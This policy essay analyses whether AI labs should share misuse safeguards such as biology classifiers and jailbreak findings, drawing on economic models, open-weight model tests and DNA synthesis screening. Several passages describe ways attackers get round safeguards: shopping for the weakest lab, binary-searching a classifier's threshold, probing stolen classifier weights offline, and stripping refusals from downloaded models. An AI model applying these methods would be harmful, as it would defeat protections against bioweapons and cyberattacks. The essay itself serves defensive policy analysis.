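**Attackers may not know which lab is weakest.** The ranking can change within weeks. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on July 2, 2026, weeks after the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone from refusing 45.5% of the dangerous questions to refusing 73.5%, while Grok 4.20 had dropped from 80.2% to 68.0%, so the two had changed places. An attacker relying on last month's reputation could easily choose badly. AI labs are therefore probably better described by what Cornes (2007) calls "weaker-link" goods, which fall between a sum and a weakest link because everyone's effort counts but low efforts count for more. That puts the truth somewhere between the first two columns of the table, and C's improvement is worth far more than A's in both. But an attacker who can open several accounts can easily find out which lab is weakest. Timm, Struppek and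 colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that the cost of breaking the safeguards on hosted models varied more than a hundredfold, and they warn that attackers could "shop around".

**Labs also differ in capability**, which can reverse the answer. Suppose an attacker who gets past the safeguards has a 60% chance of carrying out the plan with A's model, 10% with B's and 1% with C's. Multiplying these by the rates at which the safeguards fail gives an overall chance of success of 1.2% with A, 1.0% with B and 0.4% with C. A is now the weakest link despite having the best safeguards, because it offers the attacker the best chance of success. Halving A's failure rate is worth doing, although it only pushes the attacker to B, and sharing with C achieves nothing. Something like this may hold for the hardest cyberattacks, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK institute's toughest network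 every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

**C may not want the help.** A better classifier would still use C's computing power and block some of its honest customers, and C bears little of the harm the classifier would prevent. Anthropic published the design of a two-stage classifier that needs little computing power in January 2026, yet the refusal rates that Marshall and colleagues measured months later still differed by 90 percentage points. Those tests cover trained refusals as well as filters, so they don't show which labs adopted which methods, but they make it hard to believe that a lack of published methods is the main obstacle. Gemini's improvement shows that a lab can close much of a gap within weeks once it decides to, while still answering nearly as many harmless questions as before.

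To deal with a reluctant member, Varian proposes a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and a party that falls below it pays the others' losses. If the court sets the right level, each party does best by meeting it as long as the rest do. This works better than making everyone pay for any failure, which doesn't generally produce the right effort from a weakest link. But the rule requires a court that can measure the strength of a safeguard and has authority over the careless lab, and neither is certain.

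Marshall and colleagues want a common definition of dangerous biology, but they point out that uniform approaches could leave every model with the same blind spot. They already found one, an unnamed topic on which most of the 52 models answered every question. Shared failures weaken a single lab's layered safeguards, but across labs they can reduce an attacker's chance of success, since the attacker has to beat only one lab. If labs A, B and C each let through 2% of dangerous requests, an attacker who tries all three succeeds about 5.9% of the time when their failures are independent, but only 2% of the time when they miss the same requests. The main drawback of a shared filter is that a newly discovered way around it works on the most capable model as soon as it works on the others.

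### Models that anyone can download

The most serious objection to the case for sharing concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's hosted safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring. Users can often remove the refusal training that remains. If the example also included a lab D that published its weights, every attempt using D's model would get through. An attacker for whom D's model was good enough would use it, and nothing A shared with B or C would stop them.

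Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Beijing-based Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that had tested Anthropic's repaired classifier, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added public jailbreaks. It never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without the malicious wording. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested the model only through prompts and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it.

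Other testers found even fewer refusals. The non-profit SaferAI, whose results appear in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Marshall and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 refused 33.4% of their dangerous biology questions. The figures differ because the testers used different questions, and a model that reacts mainly to sinister wording will look much safer on some tests than on others. Weak refusals aren't limited to Chinese models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best open-weight model in the BioTIER tests, refused 47.1%.

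A stronger Chinese model followed within weeks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and has since released its weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two government bodies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In one run out of ten, Kimi K3 also completed the simulated company network that no model had finished before April. It was still well behind the leaders, averaging 17 of that network's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

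According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far. The institute calls the lag preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards.

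So hosted safeguards mainly guard against misuse of abilities that the best closed models have and the best open ones lack. Sharing them is valuable among labs whose models are ahead of anything downloadable. That value lasts some months for any particular ability, but it continues overall because the leading labs keep adding new abilities. For a lab whose hosted model is no better than GLM-5.2, a borrowed classifier would stop only attackers too lazy or unskilled to download an open model. The lag estimate covers only cyber ability, and AISI warns against applying it to other fields, so the position in biology is less clear.

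Unlike hosted classifiers, some safeguards can survive the release of a model's weights. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, or train a model so that later tampering is less effective. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI used some of these techniques for its gpt-oss models and reported that versions deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its high-risk thresholds. How well the techniques work against real attackers remains uncertain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives one reason for doubt, which is O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Nobody has yet built a tamper-resistant defence against that. A lab that wanted to make open models safer would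 therefore have to share its knowledge of how to filter training data, since its hosted classifiers would be of little use.

Another developer can also undo a lab's precaution of withholding model weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

### The companies that make DNA

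Manufacturers of synthetic DNA have faced a similar problem for more than two decades. A biologist sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company builds the molecule and posts it back. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse. A company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks take money and staff time and delay some honest orders. A competitor that skips them avoids the expense and delay, and the people whom screening protects are mostly not customers of either company.

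The careful companies responded by cooperating. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which dates from 2009, uses a common protocol to check both sequences and customers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC)*. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, went further and backed a free screening tool called the Common Mechanism. In its proposal for a global framework, NTI stressed that screening should be cheaper, standardised and open to companies new to the market. Sharing screening in this way is close to A handing its safeguards to C.

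NTI's undated estimate is that the consortium's members hold about 80% of the world market, which implies that roughly one order in five goes unscreened. That inference is rough, since a small company may fill many cheap orders and some non-members may screen. Coverage of 80% would stop four out of five people who chose a supplier at random, but it would barely hinder someone who knew which companies don't screen.

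Cooperation and cheaper tools have not closed that gap, and the companies that screen now want a law. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and scientists in an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. The think tank FAI helped organise the letter and announced it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the letter calls voluntary compliance insufficient and that its signatories include executives of two consortium members, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Companies that already screen would gain commercially if their rivals had to pay for it too, so their support is partly self-interested, but they also have the longest experience of the voluntary system. One signatory, writing in The Scientist, objects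 even to separate state laws, such as a bill in California, arguing that a patchwork would be "easy to route around".

The AI executives have their own reason to care about screening at DNA manufacturers, because it works whichever model the attacker used, including a downloaded one with its refusals removed. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists screening among the "societal safeguards" that lower the chance that misuse succeeds, and concludes that no single organisation can manage these risks alone. Screening has to keep improving, because AI tools can disguise a dangerous sequence by rewriting it or splitting it up, and upgraded screening tools catch only some of these attempts. It also covers only biology, because a hacker with a downloaded model doesn't have to place an equivalent order that a supplier could check.

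## Whether a lab gains by sharing its safeguards

In the three-lab example, lab A has the best safeguards and lab C the worst, and the calculations so far include only the public's gain from A helping C. A's own gains and losses are different. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone makes a determined attempt at misuse, and that this person goes to C, whose safeguards fail 40% of the time. The yearly chance of an incident is then 2%. If A shares its safeguards and C's failure rate drops to 10%, the chance falls to 0.5%.

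If an attacker used C's model to cause an incident, A would still suffer from public backlash and hurried regulation. If that costs A $10 billion, cutting the yearly chance of an incident by 1.5 percentage points is worth $150 million a year to A. If the incident costs society $1 trillion in total, the same cut is worth $15 billion a year to society. A's advantage is the yearly profit it would lose if C had equally good safeguards. A lab that cares only about profit withholds its safeguards whenever this advantage is worth more than $150 million.

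| A's share of society's loss | Yearly value of sharing to A | If the advantage is $50 million | If it is $500 million | If it is $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% ($1 billion) | $15 million | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |
| 1% ($10 billion) | $150 million | Shares | Withholds | Withholds |
| 5% ($50 billion) | $750 million | Shares | Shares | Withholds |
| 20% ($200 billion) | $3 billion | Shares | Shares | Shares |

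The public would want A to share in all twelve cases. The bottom row applies only to labs worth at least $200 billion.

The $150 million estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. A manager who puts the yearly chance of an attempt at 0.5% will value sharing at $15 million. If attackers pick a lab at random, sharing is worth $50 million. If officials and customers blame only C, A loses little and may even gain C's customers, so it has no selfish reason to help. But the competitive advantage of keeping a safeguard private may be small too. A filter against bioweapons mostly protects people who aren't the lab's customers, so it may belong in the $50 million column. A classifier that spares biologists needless refusals probably belongs further right.

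### What the other lab does with the help

The calculation assumes that C accepts the help and keeps up its own work. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, worked out what happens when the recipient cuts back instead. They considered two firms, each protecting its own data and spending on security only as long as the spending saves more than it costs. When the firms share information, part of what one spends also protects the other.

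In the simplest version, a dollar of a partner's shared work replaces a dollar of a firm's own. If each firm would spend $10 million alone, and a binding rule makes both share half of what they learn, each spends about $6.7 million and gets the benefit of another $3.3 million from its partner. Both firms get the same protection as before for a third less money, so the rule saves money but doesn't prevent any more breaches.

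In more general versions of the model, sharing can raise or lower security. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which sharing cuts a firm's spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units and raises its chance of a breach from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because the saving exceeds the added expected loss from breaches. This outcome is fine if the firm bears the whole loss, but an AI lab that did the same would keep the saving while the public bore nearly all of the extra risk. In the three-lab example, if C relaxed its efforts and its failure rate ended up at 25% instead of 10%, sharing would be worth $75 million to A, half the original figure.

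Gordon and colleagues find that when two firms each choose how much to share, neither shares anything. A firm gets no direct benefit from sharing, because its own losses don't depend on whether its partner suffers a breach. Sharing also does it some harm, because the partner responds by spending less on security and so has less to share in return. The limited evidence they had was consistent with this. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told one of the industry sharing centres that the US government had been promoting since 1998.

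The assumption that losses are independent fits AI labs worst. In the example, an incident at C costs A $10 billion, and the $150 million comes entirely from that link, so "share nothing" is too strong a prediction for labs. The other half of the result, that recipients economise, applies well to them.

Gordon and colleagues also designed a remedy. The sharing organisation would charge each member for the losses that other members suffer, and pay that member a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everybody behaved ideally. Each member would then treat the others' losses as its own, and on average the charges and payments would cancel out. The organisation would need to know how each member's spending affects that member's chance of a breach, which nobody knows for AI safeguards. A charge that also covered the public's losses would be more than any lab could pay.

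### Sharing between rivals

Gordon and colleagues left out competition for customers. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) included it in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms sell similar products. Each first chooses how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then sets its price. A firm's sales rise with its own security spending and fall somewhat with its rival's. Its sales also rise when the rival shares information, because customers trust a firm that learns from others. But a firm that shares a lot risks leaks about its own breaches, which drive customers away.

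Under these assumptions, when one firm shares more or spends more, the other does best by doing more of both. The gain from sharing is larger when the two products are closer substitutes. Information from A makes B's product more attractive, so B can raise its price, which lets A raise its own. These price increases matter most where customers switch easily and price competition is strongest. Larger firms also gain more, because the benefit applies to more sales.

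In a version of the model where one firm commits to a level of sharing before the other decides, the first firm shares more than it would if both chose at once, because it knows its commitment will lead the other to share more too. This is the closest thing in the formal literature to Anthropic's "race to the top".

All of this depends on customers rewarding the sharing. Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither firm shares anything if shared information lowers demand. Buyers of AI models care about leaks of their own data, so the assumption fits safeguards that protect customers. It fits a bioweapons filter poorly, because few customers would notice an improvement.

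A second assumption is that the cost of security doesn't grow with sales. When Gal-Or and Ghose drop this assumption, free-riding returns. If sharing lowers a rival's cost on every sale, the rival can cut its prices, which may leave the sharing firm worse off. AI classifiers fit this case because they run on every request. Sharing a design as efficient as Anthropic's second would greatly reduce costs for a competitor still running something like Anthropic's first.

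But a lab that runs hardly any classifiers has no such cost to cut, and would spend more if it adopted A's design. A therefore risks the least price competition by helping the weakest lab, which is also where its help does most for safety. This holds only if C could sell its model without A's help. If regulators were keeping C's best model off the market because it lacked good safeguards, A's help would create a competitor.

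### Sharing in return

A might give away a safeguard that earns it more than $150 million if it got something back. Suppose that A and B each know something the other doesn't. Each disclosure lowers the risk enough to save both labs $150 million a year, and also shifts $200 million of yearly profit from the lab that discloses to the lab that learns. These are A's yearly payoffs:

| | B shares | B withholds |
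|---|---|---|
| A shares | $300 million | –$50 million |
| A withholds | $350 million | $0 |

Both labs do much better if both share their safeguards than if neither does. But each lab is $50 million better off withholding its own, whatever the other does.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used a table of this kind to ask when competing AI developers will cooperate. All three were then at OpenAI. By cooperation they meant keeping up an acceptable level of spending on safety while racing, so applying their reasoning to the sharing of safeguards extends it a little. A lab should cooperate if

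p × a + (1 – p) × b > p × c + (1 – p) × d,

where p is its estimate of the chance that the other lab cooperates, a is its payoff if both do, b its payoff if it cooperates alone, c its payoff if only the other does, and d its payoff if neither does. Cooperation becomes more likely when p, a or b goes up, or when c or d goes down. Askell and colleagues call these conditions high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

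In the table above, trust alone isn't enough to make sharing worthwhile, since A loses $50 million by sharing even if it is certain that B will share. If a lab that takes without sharing must pay a $100 million penalty, its payoff falls from $350 million to $250 million. Trust then matters a great deal, because A should share if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

Repetition helps in the same way. If B would stop sharing for good after being cheated, A chooses between $300 million every year and $350 million once with nothing afterwards. A should keep sharing as long as it values next year's dollar at 15 cents or more today, which nearly any company does. But this assumes that B notices the cheating. Askell and colleagues admit that a company may not be able to tell whether another is keeping its word. This is a severe problem for safeguards, because a lab that hides its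 worst jailbreak looks just like a lab that hasn't found one. Askell and colleagues also warn that if AI progresses fast enough, the contest may resemble a single round, in which future goodwill counts for little.

They suggest opening up in small steps, so that neither side would gain much by cheating at any one of them. As a worst case, they also assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, and they point out that treating companies this way can make it come true.

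### Each lab's part of the hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the incentive to race among three labs that choose how much of their computing power to put into making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a "prize", Gan's term for commercial leadership.

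Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. For labs acting together, the answer is r, the rate at which they discount future money. For a lab that races, it is

N × r + κ × (N – 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth. With Gan's figures, the labs acting together accept a delay that lowers the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, and a racing lab insists on 8.3. Of the difference, 0.5 comes from ignoring the other labs' share of the harm and about 7.5 from the contest. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, so the split follows largely from that choice.

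The setting is loss of control over AI, with a fixed effort on safety, and nobody in it misuses a model or shares a safeguard. But A weighs the same two things, a harm that it counts only in part and an edge over rivals. Gan's figures also leave out losses to anyone except the labs. In the three-lab example, if each lab would lose $10 billion, the three labs acting together would value better safeguards at C at $450 million a year. That is three times what A would count alone, but only 3% of what the safeguards are worth to society. An agreement in the labs' common interest would therefore close only a small part of the gap.

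Sharing safeguards may reduce risk by less than expected. Gan finds that when safety research becomes more productive, racing labs speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Something similar could happen with misuse, because labs now justify releasing strong models by pointing to their safeguards. A lab that receives a better filter may use it to release a more dangerous model sooner.

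Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together, because none could get ahead. This doesn't carry over to safeguards, because sharing them would take away a commercial reason to build them.

### Would labs invest less if they had to share?

This is the best argument for letting labs keep their safeguards private, and one can choose figures that support it. Suppose A's safeguard costs $250 million a year to develop and maintain, and brings in $400 million a year while only A has it.

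| Rule | A's yearly gain before costs | After costs | Does A build it? | Yearly chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A may keep it private | $400 million | $150 million | Yes | 2% |
| A must share at once | $150 million | –$100 million | No | 2% |
| A must share after six months | $275 million | $25 million | Yes | 1.25% in the first year |
| A must share at once and gets a $120 million grant | $270 million | $20 million | Yes | 0.5% |

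A rule that forces A to share at once ends the project, as the argument implies. But the chance of an incident is 2% in the first row too, because the attacker goes to C either way. Secrecy protects A's investment without making the public safer. The investment would protect the public if A were the attacker's best target, as it can be when A's model is much more capable than the others. The argument is therefore strongest for the leading lab's newest abilities, which rivals' models don't yet have, and weakens as rivals catch up.

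Less spending doesn't always mean less safety. Three labs that each pay to discover the same jailbreak, for example, spend more than they need to. In the simplest case that Gordon and colleagues studied, firms that shared spent a third less and were just as secure. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists avoiding redundant work and raising the industry's minimum standard among the reasons for labs to exchange methods.

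It is also unclear how much labs' investment in safeguards depends on gaining an advantage over competitors. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that fixing frequent failures wins customers but preventing a rare disaster brings no reliable advantage, and thinks that competing labs neglect it. If that is right, forcing labs to share bioweapons safeguards would remove little commercial incentive to develop them. Labs have nevertheless put a lot of work into such safeguards since 2025, so they must have some motive other than winning customers.

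### Other reasons to invest

A lab that shares its safeguards keeps part of the benefit. If it needs a strong filter before it can release its best model, it still needs one after its rivals have copied the design. It also keeps the computing power that a leaner classifier saves and the customers that a more precise one retains. It loses only the advantage it had because its rivals' safeguards were worse. Anthropic published the design of its first classifiers and still developed a cheaper generation. But that is one company, and it chose what to reveal. A rule requiring it to hand over training data and records of failures could discourage such work more.

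Legal requirements can motivate a company to invest in safety when the market doesn't. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Bad advice from the model hurts the agencies, so they are willing to pay for a safer one. The supplier may still invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

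Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. In this account, the supplier earns something from safety because its customers bear the cost of accidents. A customer such as a travel agency doesn't bear the cost of an epidemic, so the supplier loses that income and a legal minimum matters more.

Liability is a weaker motive for sharing safeguards than it looks. Trout found that a sudden bill of $20 billion might have bankrupted some start-ups, but not Google or Microsoft, based on mid-2025 finances that are now well out of date. Trout doubted that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently even if they had to keep that sum in cash, because they believe they are in a race that decides the future. Liability also makes lab A pay only when someone misuses A's own model, which gives A a reason to build good safeguards, even if it must share them, but no reason to help lab C.

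American nuclear operators found a reason to help each other after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout recounts that they saw they were "hostages of each other", since one bad plant could turn the public against them all. They set up an institute that inspects and grades plants and passes on good practice. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership in the institute and uses its inspections when setting premiums. A scheme in the chemical industry was less successful, which Askell and colleagues suggest is because the nuclear institute is backed by a federal regulator with real sanctions.

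The nuclear case supports reciprocal sharing, with two reservations. The operators organised themselves only after the accident. Most were also regional monopolies with few customers to lose to each other, so they had much less to gain from secrecy than AI labs do.

Trout wants something similar for AI: compulsory insurance against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that the labs own. The insurer could pay for safety research on behalf of all its members, and none of them could free-ride because all would be paying. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company didn't fund the research. Trout concedes that insurers wouldn't pay for speculative new ways of building AI systems that have no bearing on their members' existing products. An insurer could well pay for better filters, which protect products already on sale, but it would not reach a lab outside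 the scheme.

Public money is the most direct remedy. In the example, a grant of just over $100 million makes A willing to build a safeguard that it must share. If A could keep the safeguard private, it would take more than $250 million to persuade A to share it. Both sums are far smaller than the public's gain of $15 billion a year, though that gain depends on the invented size of the disaster. A government could also offer a prize to any lab that published a filter meeting a set standard. It would then pay nothing for failed attempts, but it would need a way to tell whether the filter works. A filter that stops every known jailbreak may fail against a new one a month later, so a careful funder would hold back part of the prize until attackers had had time to try to break the filter.

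## Reasons for secrecy and whom each one excludes

A grant can make up for a lost commercial edge, but a lab may also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to its rivals. The legal scholar Peter Swire separated security motives from competitive ones in a 2006 article on software companies and government agencies. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which summarises the article, an organisation deciding what to disclose makes two largely independent judgements: whether disclosure would help or hurt security, and whether it would help or hurt the organisation against its competitors. Either judgement can favour openness. A company may publish a technical standard because wide use brings in customers, and it may hide the layout of its defences even though no competitor wants to copy them.

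Labeling a safeguard a matter of "competitive advantage" or "shared risk" doesn't settle whether a lab should keep it private. Labs have kept some safeguards in each category private and disclosed others.

| | The lab keeps it private | The lab shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | The training examples behind Anthropic's more precise biology filter for Fable 5 | Anthropic's two-stage classifier design, published in January 2026 |
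| Shared risk | OpenAI's detailed biological threat scenarios for GPT-6 Astra | The common scale for rating jailbreaks that OpenAI is working on with other companies |

Anthropic published its two-stage design but not its training examples, though both help it commercially. OpenAI withholds its threat scenarios because an attacker could use them, and customers don't choose a model for its maker's threat scenarios. A severity scale becomes more useful as more labs adopt it.

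"Private" is a crude heading because OpenAI showed its threat scenarios to selected outsiders. A lab's reason for secrecy usually justifies excluding some readers but not others.

### Five reasons

| Reason for secrecy | Whom the lab has grounds to exclude | Who could still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would copy the work | Other labs, and the public, since rivals read what the public reads | Auditors and governments |
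| Attackers would learn from it | The public | Auditors, governments and labs that can keep it safe |
| It would make rivals' models more capable in general | Other labs and the public | Auditors and governments |
| Publishing takes staff time | Nobody | Anyone willing to read rough notes |
| It would bring lawsuits or bad press | Nobody for long | Auditors and governments above all |

A lab that fears copying can still let in an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, because an auditor doesn't sell a competing model. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes such audits, in which an outside body would see all of a lab's safety research and certify that the lab shares what matters. If a lab cites trade secrets to keep such an auditor out, it either doubts the auditor's discretion or has some other reason. That doubt can be reasonable, for example if the auditor also advises a competitor.

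A lab that says it is withholding a jailbreak from the public to keep it from attackers needs another reason to withhold it from a well-secured competitor whose model has the same weakness. The competitor is not an attacker and has its own reasons to stop them. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other, but that is a separate constraint.

The worry about general capabilities is sometimes genuine. The same essay gives the example of training models on human ratings, which researchers intended to make AI do what people want, but which also made chatbots commercially successful. Few safeguards against misuse carry this danger, though research on a model's internal activity might also reveal ways to make the model more efficient. One way to judge a lab's sincerity is to check whether it uses the capability gain in its own products. If it does, and denies the gain only to others,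 it is keeping an ordinary trade secret.

Lack of time explains why a lab hasn't written a paper, but not why it won't share its internal notes on request or publish the short, rough research notes that the essay recommends.

Avoiding legal and public-relations exposure is the weakest justification for secrecy, though perhaps a common motive. A lab that invents a safeguard too expensive to use may prefer that nobody hears of it, because critics would ask why the lab doesn't use it. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the essay's writer that staff found it much harder to publish work on a problem without also publishing a solution. This kind of secrecy keeps information from the people whose job is to hold the lab to account.

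This reason for secrecy still deserves a little weight. A preliminary finding may be wrong, and a few weeks of checking can prevent a false alarm. Staff also have less reason to look for holes if any reported hole could take their lab's best model off sale, as happened to Fable 5. Regulators could reduce that problem by promising to keep reports confidential and respond in proportion, which would be better than labs leaving them uninformed.

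### When a rival can't keep a secret

A reason to keep information from attackers is also a reason to keep it from a rival that is easy to hack. Suppose lab A knows a jailbreak that works on several companies' models and tells five recipients, each with an independent 2% chance per year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 9.6%. If A also tells lab C, which has a 20% chance of leaking it, the total rises to about 27.7%.

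C's poor security gives A a reason to exclude C that is unrelated to competition. A should apply the same test to auditors and government offices with poor security, and should be willing to share with C once C's security improves. If A still refuses then, security was not its only reason.

But excluding C completely could be worse than the leak, because C may have the weakest safeguards as well as the weakest security. A can leave out the attack's wording and send C only a new filter rule or a description of the general type of trick. That is less useful to C than the full wording, but also less useful to an attacker who steals it. A could also test C's model and report only the result, but C's logs would then contain the prompts.

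According to *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of Swire's 2004 article, disclosure may alert attackers to a weakness they had missed, but it may also show defenders how to fix it. Publishing does the most good when the defenders are numerous and nobody can reach them privately. Only a few companies run frontier models, and A can contact each of them, so it can get most of the benefit without publishing. People who build products on downloaded models are numerous and often anonymous, so A could reach them only by publishing.

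### Kerckhoffs's principle and filters that anyone can probe

Computer security experts often distrust secrecy as a defence. This tradition goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It makes sense to keep only the key secret because it is short and an army can change it every day, while the cipher's design is built into many machines, known to many people, and takes years to replace.

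Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from this tradition. They accept that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder, so they don't call for publishing everything. But they warn against relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it creates false confidence and prevents outside criticism that would improve the system. They also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix the flaws found.

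Classifiers fit the principle badly because they have no key. A password checker rejects everything except one string, and there are too many possible strings to try them all. A biology classifier has to allow a huge variety of honest requests and block a few dangerous ones, so an attacker needs to find only one wording of a dangerous request that it fails to block. The lab then has no small secret it could change to shut the attacker out again.

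An attacker can also search for the filter's threshold without inside knowledge. Suppose 1,000 versions of a request are ordered from blatant to innocent-sounding, and the filter blocks every version up to some point and allows the rest. By trying the middle version and then halving the remaining range each time, the attacker finds that point in about ten attempts. Real filters are less orderly, but the example shows that a secret threshold gives little protection if attackers can keep trying without penalty.

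Repeated attempts are risky on a monitored service, since about half of those ten attempts would trip the filter and count against the account. The central variable in Swire's 2004 analysis is how easily attackers can repeat their attempts. Secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can probe easily and repeatedly, as they can with mass-market software. A hosted classifier falls somewhere between the two, because account monitoring makes each probe riskier, but being able to open new accounts easily reduces that risk.

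Someone with a copy of the classifier's weights can test millions of prompts on their own computer, without being monitored or risking a ban, and then send the lab's system only the wording that worked. This gives the lab a strong reason to guard the weights, even though a competitor with a different model would have almost no use for them.

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) is more critical of secrecy. It applies the engineering principle of "open design" to machine learning and concludes that hiding information from attackers provides only limited security, because motivated attackers find a way around it. It was published four years before ChatGPT, so it could not consider companies that monitor hundreds of millions of users and ban some of them. Its conclusion probably still holds for patient, well-funded attackers.

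Kerckhoffs's principle remains useful as a standard for testing. A lab can give its testers the design and written policy and measure how much sooner they succeed than testers who have only an ordinary account. The difference, in hours or dollars, is roughly how much protection the secrecy adds. OpenAI's testers did better with inside information of this kind, so Astra's safeguards probably depend on secrecy to some extent. A careful lab would assume the secret will get out and judge whether the remaining protection is enough.

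### A biology classifier in parts

The table covers the classifier that would probably have stopped the graduate student's request for help with a respiratory virus. It lists each part that a lab could disclose separately and the widest audience that the part's risks seem to allow.

| Part | Who could see it | Reason for excluding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Everyone, perhaps after some months | Rivals would copy it before the lab had recovered its costs |
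| Written policy | An outline for everyone; the full rules for auditors, governments and well-secured labs | Attackers would write their requests around the rules |
| Training data: dangerous examples | Auditors, governments and well-secured labs | Attackers could learn from the examples |
| Training data: harmless examples | Auditors, and other labs if the owner agrees | Rivals would copy them |
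| Classifier weights | The lab, with auditors testing on its computers | Attackers could search for gaps offline |
| Alarm thresholds | The lab, auditors and governments | Attackers would stay just below them |
| Test results | Overall rates for everyone; misses by topic for auditors, governments and well-secured labs | Attackers would head for the weak topics |
| Records of failures | Governments and any lab whose model may share the weakness; everyone after all of them have repaired it | Attackers would reuse them |
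| Intelligence about attackers | Governments and well-secured labs | Attackers would change their habits, and customers have a right to privacy |

Splitting the training data matters because its two parts benefit different people. The filter learns what to block from the dangerous examples, which mainly protects the public. It learns what to allow from harmless ones, such as ordinary questions about vaccines or lab technique, and this mainly pleases customers. A lab that wants to keep its commercial advantage could therefore withhold the harmless examples and share the dangerous ones with a trusted competitor. It could also publish the harmless examples and keep the dangerous ones secret, because a list of innocent biology questions endangers nobody.

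Dangerous examples cost money to produce, so a lab may reasonably want payment for them. That is a reason to charge for the examples rather than keep them secret. The risk of shared blind spots is a better objection to sharing, and a reason to share only some of the examples.

A sixth reason for secrecy, the lab's duty to its customers, applies to intelligence about attackers. Account data that reveal an attacker's habits may include details about people who did nothing wrong. A lab can usually share the pattern, such as how someone split a question across accounts, without sharing names.

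I put test results near the open end of the table because outsiders need them to judge a safety claim, and a lab's embarrassment at a poor result is not a reason to hide it. Marshall and colleagues made a similar choice in their BioTIER tests, publishing each model's refusal rate but not naming the topic that most models never refused.

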